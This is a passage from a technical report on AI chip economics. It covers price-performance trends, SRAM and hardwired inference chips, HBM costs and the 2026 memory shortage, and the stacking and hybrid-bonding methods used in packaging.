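Speed grew faster per watt than per dollar because prices rose faster than power. The last row matters most to someone who runs a model alone, since memory bandwidth limits decode for a single user. At 8% a year, bandwidth per dollar takes nine years to double. Operators with many users can benefit from the faster arithmetic, but they need ever larger batches because FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew by about a third each year. If that continued for five years, the number of users needed to keep the hypothetical machine's arithmetic units fully busy would rise from 125 to about 500.

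The growth in FP16 speed also includes gains that will not recur. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the study uses their FP32 speed for earlier years. The switch to FP16 and then to tensor cores raised speed roughly tenfold, or about 14% a year over 18 years. Without that gain, speed per dollar would have grown by about 24% a year instead of 41%. This rough calculation suggests that the study's long-run trend is too optimistic as a forecast.

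### Why estimates of the trend differ

Epoch AI's current figure for price-performance is higher. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The uncertainty is large because the three years of data include only one such switch, and Epoch AI puts the true rate between 36% and 66% a year.

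The choice of chips explains part of the difference. The MIT study counts every Nvidia datacenter GPU equally, regardless of sales. Epoch AI covers 24 chips from several companies and gives the most weight to those buyers spent the most on. Epoch AI's older estimate, which Del Sozzo and colleagues cite for comparison, was only 30% a year. For that estimate, Epoch AI used about 170 devices, many rarely used, and measured tensor cores separately from ordinary ones, so the introduction of tensor cores did not appear as a gain.

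The measured improvement in chips also depends on the number format. The MIT study uses FP16 where possible. Epoch AI now multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many calculations on numbers half as long shows no improvement. The B300 still gains by this measure because its FP4 arithmetic is more than twice as fast as its FP8 arithmetic (3.1 times). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses Epoch AI's FP32 data, so it leaves out much of the benefit of shorter numbers.

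The two also use different prices. Nvidia rarely publishes an official price for its best GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar figures. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, such as $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and corrects for inflation. Without that correction, its growth rate is 45%, close to the MIT study's 41%. For Google's chips, it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is one reason the TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar.

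Rental prices would give another trend, because rent changes with demand and covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit as well as the chip. In a shortage, the rent for an old GPU can rise, so a dollar buys less computing from the same chip.

Estimates of energy efficiency vary similarly. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found a slower trend for leading chips than the MIT study's 55%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of complete machines grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At these three rates, the energy needed for a given calculation halves every 1.6 to 2.4 years.

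All these figures rest on theoretical peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on work tasks and estimated the dollar value of its output, minus running costs, per megajoule of energy. The B200 produced $536, a third more than the older H100's $402, although the B200's theoretical peak FP16 speed per watt is at least 60% higher. AMD's MI350X produced only $124. Spreading the same tasks over eight H100s used more than three times as much energy as running them on one and added little value.

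Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, these matter so much for agents because an agent repeatedly returns to the same long text, so a system saves much work if it can store the key-value cache and move it quickly to whichever chip needs it.

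### Keeping the whole model in SRAM

GPUs keep a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor. Some companies build inference chips that keep the weights in SRAM on the processor itself, which is much faster to read. Groq spreads a model over many ordinary-sized chips with about 230 megabytes of SRAM each. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer instead of cutting it into dies. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores, so the company can switch off the faulty ones and route data around them. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) says the WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM.

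The table shows how fast different chips run Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, for one user. The speeds come from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

| Chip | Location of the weights | Tokens per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | memory beside the processor | 230 | slow for a single user |
| Groq | SRAM on many chips | 609 | large models need hundreds of chips or more |
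| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM on one wafer | 1,936 | 44 gigabytes per wafer, 15 kilowatts |
| Taalas HC1 | fixed in the circuitry | 17,000 | runs only one model, less accurately |

The H200's result is close to the limit set by its memory bandwidth. It reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so at two bytes per weight it could produce at most 300 tokens a second for one user. But it can serve many users at once, so its disadvantage is much smaller in cost per token than in speed.

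Large models soon outgrew the SRAM designs. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill 16 Cerebras wafers or about 2,900 Groq chips, not counting the key-value cache. Designers cannot easily add more SRAM, because each bit takes six transistors. The 44 gigabytes on a Cerebras WSE-3 wafer take 2.1 trillion transistors, about half the wafer's total. SRAM cells have also almost stopped shrinking, so the WSE-3 holds only 10% more SRAM than its predecessor, although it has over 50% more transistors. At $2.00 per billion transistors, the example price for an N3 phone chip, the SRAM for R1's weights alone would cost about $64,000.

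Manufacturers now combine these chips with GPUs. AMD and Cerebras announced a system in which AMD's GPUs handle prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and Cerebras wafers handle decode. They expected to offer it in the second half of 2026. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion and presented a Groq 3 chip the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

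### Chips that contain one model

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the circuit. The chip doesn't have to read them from memory because each weight is part of the wiring that does the multiplication. A processor that fetched 8 billion one-byte weights from memory 17,000 times a second would need to read 136 trillion bytes a second, 28 times the H200's memory bandwidth.

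The method also saves space. Taalas says its first chip, the HC1, has 53 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimetre die made with TSMC's old 6-nanometre process. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those that do the arithmetic. SRAM needs 18 transistors just to store a 3-bit weight. The HC1 also needs no separate memory chips or liquid cooling. In Taalas's public demonstration of the chip, heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens a second.

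kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives Taalas's cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens, while Cerebras charged 10 cents for the same model. This comparison somewhat overstates Taalas's advantage, because its figure is a cost and Cerebras's is a price that may include profit. In a simulation, many Taalas chips running R1 together produced 12,000 tokens a second at 7.6 cents per million. At those rates, the 23,000 tokens that a version of R1 used on an average AIME problem would take about two seconds and cost less than a fifth of a cent.

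In return, the buyer gives up almost all flexibility. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that was well behind the best when the chip appeared in 2026. Customers can adjust the model with small sets of additional weights, but they can't replace it. Taalas also compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which made the answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The next chip, the HC2, is meant to use standard 4-bit numbers and hold about 20 billion weights, so R1 would need about 34 chips.

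Each new model requires new chips, but SiliconANGLE reports that Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and needs about two months to prepare the design for manufacturing. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to use its chips alongside GPUs (AMD, 2026).

Whether such chips save money depends on how long customers want the same model. Taalas promises costs 20 times lower than those of GPUs. If that figure assumes four years of use but customers abandon the model after one, the hardware cost per token quadruples and the advantage shrinks to about five times. A GPU would still be useful for the other three years because its owner could load a better model.

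## Memory, the largest cost in an AI chip

Most AI processors read the model from separate memory chips instead of holding all of it in SRAM or in their circuitry. These memory chips now cost more than the processor. They are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor and needs one transistor per bit instead of SRAM's six. Large AI processors use a fast and expensive kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies that sits beside the processor. The speed of this memory largely determines how fast a model can generate text.

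### How memory limits decode

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads at most 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) a second from its HBM, so reading the weights once takes 70 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or 8.75 milliseconds. The chip can therefore complete at most 114 decode steps a second. Each step gives a user one token, so a lone user gets at most 114 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Software can somewhat exceed this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one step. Operators can also split the model over several chips, which combines their bandwidths but adds the cost of each chip.

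Batching spreads each reading of the weights over many users, but every user also has a key-value cache, and the chip has to read all of those caches at every step:

time per step = (bytes of weights + users × bytes of cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The open model Llama 3 70B caches 163,840 numbers for each token of text. At one byte per number, the cache for a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 1.6 gigabytes. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 122 gigabytes for caches once the weights are loaded. The table shows the formula's results when the operator fills that space with users' caches.

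| Text per user | Speed for a lone user | Users that fit | Speed for each of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 114 tokens/s | 744 | 42 tokens/s | 31,000 tokens/s |
| 10,000 tokens | 112 tokens/s | 74 | 42 tokens/s | 3,100 tokens/s |
| 100,000 tokens | 93 tokens/s | 7 | 43 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s |

Ten times as much text per user cuts the total output to a tenth, which makes each token ten times as expensive. With 1,000 tokens per user, the arithmetic units would run near their peak speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed, so the first total is probably too high. With 10,000 tokens per user, the arithmetic units would be idle about 90% of the time.

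More memory capacity alone would not help much in the second case. Once 43 users share the chip, their caches are as large as the weights, and each further user increases the data read almost in proportion to the output. Even with unlimited capacity, the chip could not produce more than 4,900 tokens a second, because it has to read 1.6 gigabytes of cache for each one. Newer models store less per token, so their limit is higher.

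Ma and Patterson list several trends that increase the need for memory. Reasoning models produce long intermediate steps, which all go into the cache, and users give models longer documents to read. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a few of many separate groups of weights (DeepSeek-V3 has 256). This reduces the arithmetic, but the memory must still hold every group, and the tokens in a large batch together need most of the groups at every step.

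Chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson say that chips with huge arithmetic capacity are poorly suited to decode, and recommend that designers work on memory and the links between chips instead.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the chip's production cost as follows. The last row is the remainder.

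| Component | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost in failed packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power supply parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Nvidia doesn't publish these costs, so Epoch AI estimated them. It gave each uncertain input a range, drew a value at random from each range, added up the costs, and repeated this many times. For the processor dies, it assumed a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of 40 to 70%, most likely 60%. A wafer has room for about 63 dies of this size. At a 60% yield, about 38 of them work, and each working die costs about $450. For the memory, it assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

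Advanced packaging places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring. TSMC does this work but doesn't publish a price, so Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue and divided it by the number of Blackwell chips. The cost of failures is the least certain item, at $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its final test, all its dies and memory are lost. Epoch AI assumed that 65 to 95% of packages work. If 80% work, Nvidia has to buy $4,750 worth of dies and memory for every $3,800 worth it can sell.

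Memory accounts for about three-quarters of the loss when a package fails. If that share of the loss counts as a memory cost, HBM makes up about $3,700 of the $6,400 production cost, or 57%. On the same basis, the processor dies make up about $1,100, so halving the price of a transistor would lower the production cost by less than 10%.

Memory's share of AI chip costs has been growing across the industry. Epoch AI estimated the component cost of each AI chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and multiplied it by the number of chips made each quarter. Memory rose from 52% of this spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Total spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

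The rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If only the memory cost estimate is wrong, the range is 48 to 56% for early 2024 and 60 to 67% for late 2025. These ranges would overlap only if the memory estimate were off in one direction and all the other estimates in the opposite direction. Part of the increase comes from larger memories, since the B200 has 2.4 times as much HBM as the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers only the chips, not networking, cooling or buildings, so memory is a smaller share of a data centre's total cost.

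### How far competition could lower prices

Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, about five or six times what it costs to make, so the gross margin on the chip is around 80%. Nvidia earns a lower margin on the servers and racks in which it sells most of its chips. Its overall gross margin was 74.9% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

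If competitors forced Nvidia to accept a gross margin of 50%, about what TSMC earned in 2021, a B200 would sell for $12,800. The price could not stay as low as the $6,400 production cost for long, because Nvidia also has to pay for research, software and staff. For the quarter before, Nvidia reported operating expenses of $8.2 billion, or 9% of its $96.2 billion in revenue. Production costs were a quarter of revenue, so at the same sales volume the company would have broken even at about a third of its actual prices.

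Competition alone could therefore cut the price of Nvidia's hardware to about a third. That matches about three years of price-performance growth at the recent rate, but it could happen only once. If the hypothetical $56,000 machine sold for a third of its price, its hardware would cost $0.53 an hour instead of $1.60. With 50 users, a million tokens would then cost 10 cents instead of 25. Google already avoids most of Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips.

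The shortage of components makes such a price war unlikely for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. A rival that wanted to make more AI chips that year could have outbid phone makers for processor dies, but it would have had to outbid other AI companies for HBM.

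SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. While they can't meet demand, a new chip designer that undercuts Nvidia mostly adds another bidder for the same memory, so some of the profit Nvidia loses may go to memory makers rather than customers. TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026) reports that Micron's gross margin reached a record 75% early in the year and that the company expected 81% the next quarter. Epoch AI's figure of $2,900 for the B200's memory is the price Nvidia pays, so it includes the memory makers' profit. More competition among memory makers could lower production costs as well as profits.

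### Why HBM costs more per gigabyte

HBM is fast because it has many connections. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. Ma and Patterson's data show that makers have increased both.

| Generation | Introduced | Data connections | Bandwidth per stack | Most dies per stack | Stacks on Nvidia's chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 GB/s | 8 | 4 (V100) |
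| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 5 (H100) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 8 (Blackwell) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 8 (Rubin) |

PCs and ordinary servers use DDR memory, which is DRAM on small plug-in modules. The current generation is DDR5. According to Ma and Patterson, a typical DDR5 module has a bandwidth of 51 gigabytes a second and draws 12 watts. Matching the B200's 8 terabytes a second would take 157 of these modules, which would draw almost 1,900 watts. Five stacks of HBM4 can provide that bandwidth with about 200 watts.

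The prices of the two kinds of memory moved in opposite directions until 2025. According to Ma and Patterson, a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, a rise of about 16% a year, and the price of HBM bandwidth rose by the same factor. A gigabyte of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, cost 0.54 times as much in 2025 as in 2022, a fall of about 19% a year. The HBM figures come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 figure was presumably a forecast.

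Ma and Patterson attribute the increase to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser dies. Manufacturers have to drill tiny holes through each die, fill them with copper and join the dies precisely, and one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. In *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026), a Micron executive says that each generation of HBM is more complex and takes longer to produce. DRAM is also shrinking more slowly. The capacity of a single die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years.

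HBM also needs more silicon. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, said in August 2026 that it takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). A DRAM die consists of banks, blocks of memory that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32. Running so many banks in parallel takes extra data and power wiring, and the vertical copper connections between the dies also take up space. Sreeramaneni said the difference in wafer area grows with each generation and that Micron could reduce it only by making HBM slower. In a package with two GPU dies, memory makes up around 90% of the silicon.

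HBM therefore has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) wrote that HBM3E had been selling for four to five times as much as DDR5, which meant an HBM wafer brought in 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as a DDR5 wafer. It expected HBM3E to sell for one to two times as much as DDR5 by the end of 2026. At twice the price per gigabyte, an HBM wafer would bring in two-thirds as much as a DDR5 wafer.

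Memory makers sell HBM on annual contracts, so its price lagged behind when DDR5 prices rose sharply. TrendForce found that by the first quarter of 2026, DDR5 server modules were bringing in more revenue per wafer than HBM. Makers then had a reason to switch production back to DDR5 unless customers paid more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Epoch AI assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte for the B200's HBM3E.

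Nvidia has announced 288 gigabytes of HBM4 for its Rubin chip. At TrendForce's prices, that memory would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than the production cost of an entire B200. Rubin's memory is more than twice as fast as the B200's, so the cost per unit of bandwidth may rise little or even fall. But long conversations need capacity as well as bandwidth, and capacity will become considerably more expensive.

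The effect of memory costs on the selling price depends on whether Nvidia keeps its gross margin the same. At a margin of 75%, the price is four times the production cost, so each extra dollar spent on memory raises the price by four dollars if the margin stays the same. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by one dollar. Its gross margin barely changed during 2026, which suggests that it has raised prices roughly in proportion to costs.

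### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage began in late 2025, when AI companies increased their orders for both HBM and ordinary DRAM. S&P Global (2026) explains that the same production lines make both, so making more HBM means making less ordinary DRAM. A wafer that could hold three terabytes of DDR5 yields only one terabyte of HBM. AI data centres also contain many ordinary servers, which run the programs that AI agents use and prepare data for the GPUs. Micron's executive told Cutress that companies had invested too little in these servers for years and then suddenly needed them. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that large cloud companies were stockpiling DDR5 for the next two years.

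Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, by 58 to 63% in the second and by 13 to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expected a further 10 to 15% in the fourth. Together these increases would multiply the price by about four within a year. Tom's Hardware says the increases slowed after June, although supply had not improved, because consumer electronics makers could not pass any more of the cost on to their customers.

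In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash, the slower memory used for storage, would take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high, because TrendForce expected total capital spending to grow by only 50% that year. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would then have to fall by about 10%. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 DRAM and flash revenue, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

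The shortage has made phones and PCs more expensive as well. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and fixed AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The table shows IDC's forecasts from December.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average phone price | +28.7% | +16.5%, to $682 |
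| Phone shipments | −14% | −12.6%, to 953 million |
| PC shipments | −13.9% | −11.2%, to 227 million |

IDC also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. HP said in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, compared with 15 to 18% a quarter earlier.

Cheap phones are disappearing fastest, because memory is a larger part of their cost and their makers had almost no profit to give up. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower than a year earlier. IDC expects about 180 million phones below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

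The shortage has reversed years of falling memory prices for people who want to run a model at home. The 70-gigabyte model would fit in a PC with 128 gigabytes of DDR5, but that much memory cost more than $3,399 in August 2026, six times its price a year earlier. The PC would also produce only one or two tokens a second, because two DDR5 modules deliver about 102 gigabytes a second.

### When new supply is expected

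A memory factory takes years to build. Micron executives have warned that significant new supply may not arrive until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*). Gangwar reports that IDC does not expect relief until the second half of 2028, because makers will probably use new capacity for AI and servers first. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

Prices should rise more slowly before then. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce forecasts ordinary DRAM prices will rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. That compounds to 8 to 31% over the year. Flash is already in oversupply, and TrendForce expects its price to be flat or slightly lower in the first quarter of 2027, then fall for the rest of the year. Cheaper flash would help AI chips only if manufacturers can make it transfer data fast enough, for example by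 stacking it like HBM.

Memory prices would not return to their old level as soon as the shortage ended. If TrendForce is right, ordinary DRAM will cost four to almost six times as much at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2025. DDR4 used to get 19% cheaper each year, and at that rate undoing the increase would take about seven or eight years. Prices can fall much faster when several new factories open at once, as they have after earlier shortages. Ma and Patterson expect the old pattern to return in the long run, with ordinary DRAM getting cheaper and HBM more expensive. Asked whether this was another cycle of shortage and falling prices, Micron's executive told Cutress that nobody would know for another three years.

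## Joining finished chips into a stack

Stacking puts more transistors into one package without making them smaller. HBM makers already stack up to 16 memory dies, and AMD and Intel sell processors with one die on top of another. Shrinking transistors used to give buyers twice as many for little more money. A stack of two dies costs as much as both dies plus the work of joining them, so stacking alone doesn't lower the cost per transistor.

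### Making an HBM stack

A finished DRAM wafer is about 775 microns thick (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Nearly all of that is plain silicon, which keeps the wafer from breaking. To connect each die with the ones above and below it, HBM makers run copper wires through the silicon. Such a wire is a through-silicon via, or TSV. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes the steps:

1. The manufacturer etches narrow holes into the front of the wafer, for example 5 microns wide and 50 microns deep.
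2. It coats the walls with an insulator, a barrier that keeps copper atoms out of the silicon, and a thin first layer of copper.
3. It fills the holes with copper by electroplating and polishes off the excess.
4. It attaches the wafer face down to a support and grinds the back until the copper shows, which leaves 30 to 50 microns of silicon.
5. It plates a microbump onto each via. This is a tiny copper pillar with a cap of tin-silver solder.

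Thinning the wafer makes narrow vias possible. The via in the example is ten times as deep as it is wide. At the same proportions, a via through an unthinned wafer would be 78 microns wide. A die of HBM2, the 2016 generation, already had more than 5,000 TSVs, which would take up 24 square millimetres of silicon at that width but only 0.1 square millimetres at 5 microns.

The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Heat melts the solder caps and joins the dies. SK hynix places all the dies first, melts all the joints at once and fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. Samsung puts a film between the dies, which sit 7 microns apart in its 12-die HBM3E stacks.

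### Placing the stack beside a processor

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can run to one chip. Manufacturers therefore set the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that usually contains only wiring. This is called 2.5D integration. Microbumps join the dies to the interposer, and TSVs carry signals and power down through it. Larger solder bumps join the interposer to the package substrate, a small board whose wiring is about a tenth as dense as the interposer's. Solder balls connect the substrate to the main circuit board.

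Interposers don't need the newest manufacturing technology. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) gives typical wire widths of 1 to 2 microns and vias 10 to 50 microns wide. But an interposer has to be larger than the combined area of its dies, so manufacturers print it in several exposures that must line up exactly, and a large interposer is more likely to have a defect. Intel avoids these problems by embedding small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two dies need dense wiring between them.

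The length of the processor's edge also limits how many HBM stacks can connect to it. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* that each stack needs a wide connection along that edge. A larger interposer doesn't lengthen the edge. A die twice as wide and twice as long has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory.

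### Hybrid bonding

Solder spreads sideways when it melts, so bumps that are too close together merge and cause a short circuit. The pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. For microbumps it has long been around 40 microns, and it is 30 microns in SK hynix's current HBM. The Belgian research centre imec expects solder to reach its limit at a pitch of 10 to 5 microns, according to Silicon Almanac.

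Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. The manufacturer embeds the pads in a layer of silicon oxide on each of the two surfaces and polishes both until they are almost perfectly flat, with the copper a few nanometres below the oxide. It cleans the surfaces, treats them with plasma so they stick more readily, aligns them and brings them together. If a die is thin, the manufacturer bends it slightly so that its centre touches first and contact spreads to the edges, pushing the air out. At first, only weak forces between molecules hold the oxide layers together. Heating strengthens that bond and makes the copper expand more than the oxide, so the pads close the gap and fuse.

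Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, model the three main ways in which this fails:

- If polishing removes too much copper, the pads never meet. If it removes too little, the expanding copper pushes the oxide layers apart.
- A particle one micron thick can hold the surfaces apart over a circle hundreds of microns wide. At a pitch of 6 microns, a gap 300 microns wide breaks about 2,000 connections.
- The pads can miss each other. The error should not exceed half the width of the lower pad, or a quarter of the pitch if the pad is half as wide as the pitch. That allows 1.5 microns at a pitch of 6 microns, but only 75 nanometres at a pitch of 0.3.

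Woychik and colleagues call placement accuracy one of the dominant factors in yield. Two of the eight authors work for Besi, which sells placement machines. Besi specifies an error of under 200 nanometres for one such machine, far better than a 6-micron pitch requires. In Chen and Gupta's model, particles cause much of the yield loss at a pitch of 1 micron, and alignment becomes a serious problem at 0.3 microns. For the products on sale today, cleanliness probably matters more than placement accuracy.

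### Connection density and products on sale

Halving the pitch quadruples the number of connections:

connections per square millimetre = (1,000 ÷ pitch in microns)²

The table applies this formula to pitches reported by Silicon Almanac and by Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026*.

| Method | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbumps | 40 microns | 625 | long the standard |
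| Microbumps | 30 microns | 1,100 | in SK hynix's HBM |
| Hybrid bonding | 6 microns | 28,000 | in production at TSMC |
| Hybrid bonding | 4.5 microns | 49,000 | planned by TSMC for 2029 |
| Hybrid bonding | 3 microns | 110,000 | in development |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | 1 micron | 1 million | research |
| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | 0.2 microns | 25 million | research |

Only some connections carry signals. TSMC's figures for 2026 are about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for two dies joined face to face and about 1,500 for two joined face to back. The second figure is lower because the signals have to pass through TSVs. Each die has only one face, so a stack of three or more must have at least one lower-density joint.

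AMD has sold hybrid-bonded processors in volume since its first 3D V-Cache chips, which add a die of SRAM cache to a processor die so that the processor fetches data from main memory less often. AMD says hybrid bonding fits about 15 times as many connections into the same area as microbumps. Intel began shipping its Clearwater Forest server processor, which uses hybrid bonding under the name Foveros Direct, in the first half of 2026.

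### Whole wafers or tested dies

A manufacturer can bond two whole wafers and then cut them into finished pairs, or cut up one wafer first and place its dies one by one onto the other wafer.

| | Whole wafers | Single dies |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | once for all the dies | separately for each die |
| Finest pitch shown by May 2026 | 0.2 microns (imec and EV Group) | 1 micron (CEA-Leti) |
| Speed | hundreds of dies per step | one die after another |
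| Choice of dies | same size on both wafers | any size or process |
| Defective dies | end up in the stack | the manufacturer can discard them first |

Particles also do more damage between two whole wafers than between a single die and a wafer. As contact between the wafers spreads outward from the centre, a particle can leave a trail of gaps several millimetres long. Chen and Gupta expect the gaps between a die and a wafer to usually be less than 0.2 millimetres.

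The larger problem with bonding whole wafers is that some good dies are bonded to bad ones. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and the defects fall independently, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs contain two working dies. If each wafer costs $10,000 and holds 100 dies, bonding two wafers gives 64 working pairs at $312.50 each, before the cost of bonding and any bonding failures. Pairing only dies that pass testing gives 80 pairs at $250 each, so placing dies individually is cheaper if testing and placement add less than $62.50 a pair to the cost of bonding. With 99% yield on each wafer, that margin shrinks to about $2, and whole-wafer bonding is probably cheaper.

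Woychik and colleagues name HBM as a product that suits whole-wafer bonding, but Tom's Hardware reports that HBM requires tested dies. If 95% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 44% of 16-die memory stacks would have no bad die. Even if 99% worked, the figure would be 85%, before counting any bonding failures. Whole-wafer bonding would therefore make sense for tall HBM stacks only if almost every DRAM die worked or the stack could work despite a bad one.

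### Why HBM still uses solder

Samsung said in May 2025 that it would use hybrid bonding in HBM4. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, then gave memory makers more room for solder by raising the height limit for HBM stacks from 720 microns to 775 for HBM4. A logic wafer is also 775 microns thick, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor beside it and get in the way of the cooling plate, as an SK hynix engineer explained in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*.

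A stack of that height leaves an average of 46 microns for each of 16 memory dies and a base die, including the gaps. Hybrid bonding would remove the 16 gaps, which take up 112 microns at Samsung's 7 microns each. The higher limit gave memory makers about half that much space without a new process. SK hynix has halved the gaps for its 16-die stacks. Its main difficulty is filling such narrow spaces while keeping the thin dies flat.

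Companies are now discussing a limit of 825 to 900 microns for stacks of 20 dies. A 775-micron limit would leave only 37 microns for each die. A 900-micron limit would leave 43, which is close to what SK hynix already achieves, so raising the limit again could further delay hybrid bonding.

SK hynix does not expect to use hybrid bonding before HBM5. Samsung may postpone large-scale production with hybrid bonding to 2029 or 2030, according to TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026). Chiang (2026) reports in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that cost and process-control problems, including high temperature and the hollows that polishing leaves in the copper, could delay adoption beyond HBM5. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* that industry sources still expect memory makers to need the technology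 eventually.

### What a stack costs

The cost of a working stack follows from a short formula, which *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) applies to dies on an interposer:

cost per working stack = (cost of the working dies + cost of bonding) ÷ stack yield

If one failed bond ruins the stack, the stack yield is the yield of a single bond raised to the power of the number of bonds. Stacking 16 memory dies on a base die takes 16 bonds. If each bond has a 99% yield, about 85% of the stacks work (0.99¹⁶).

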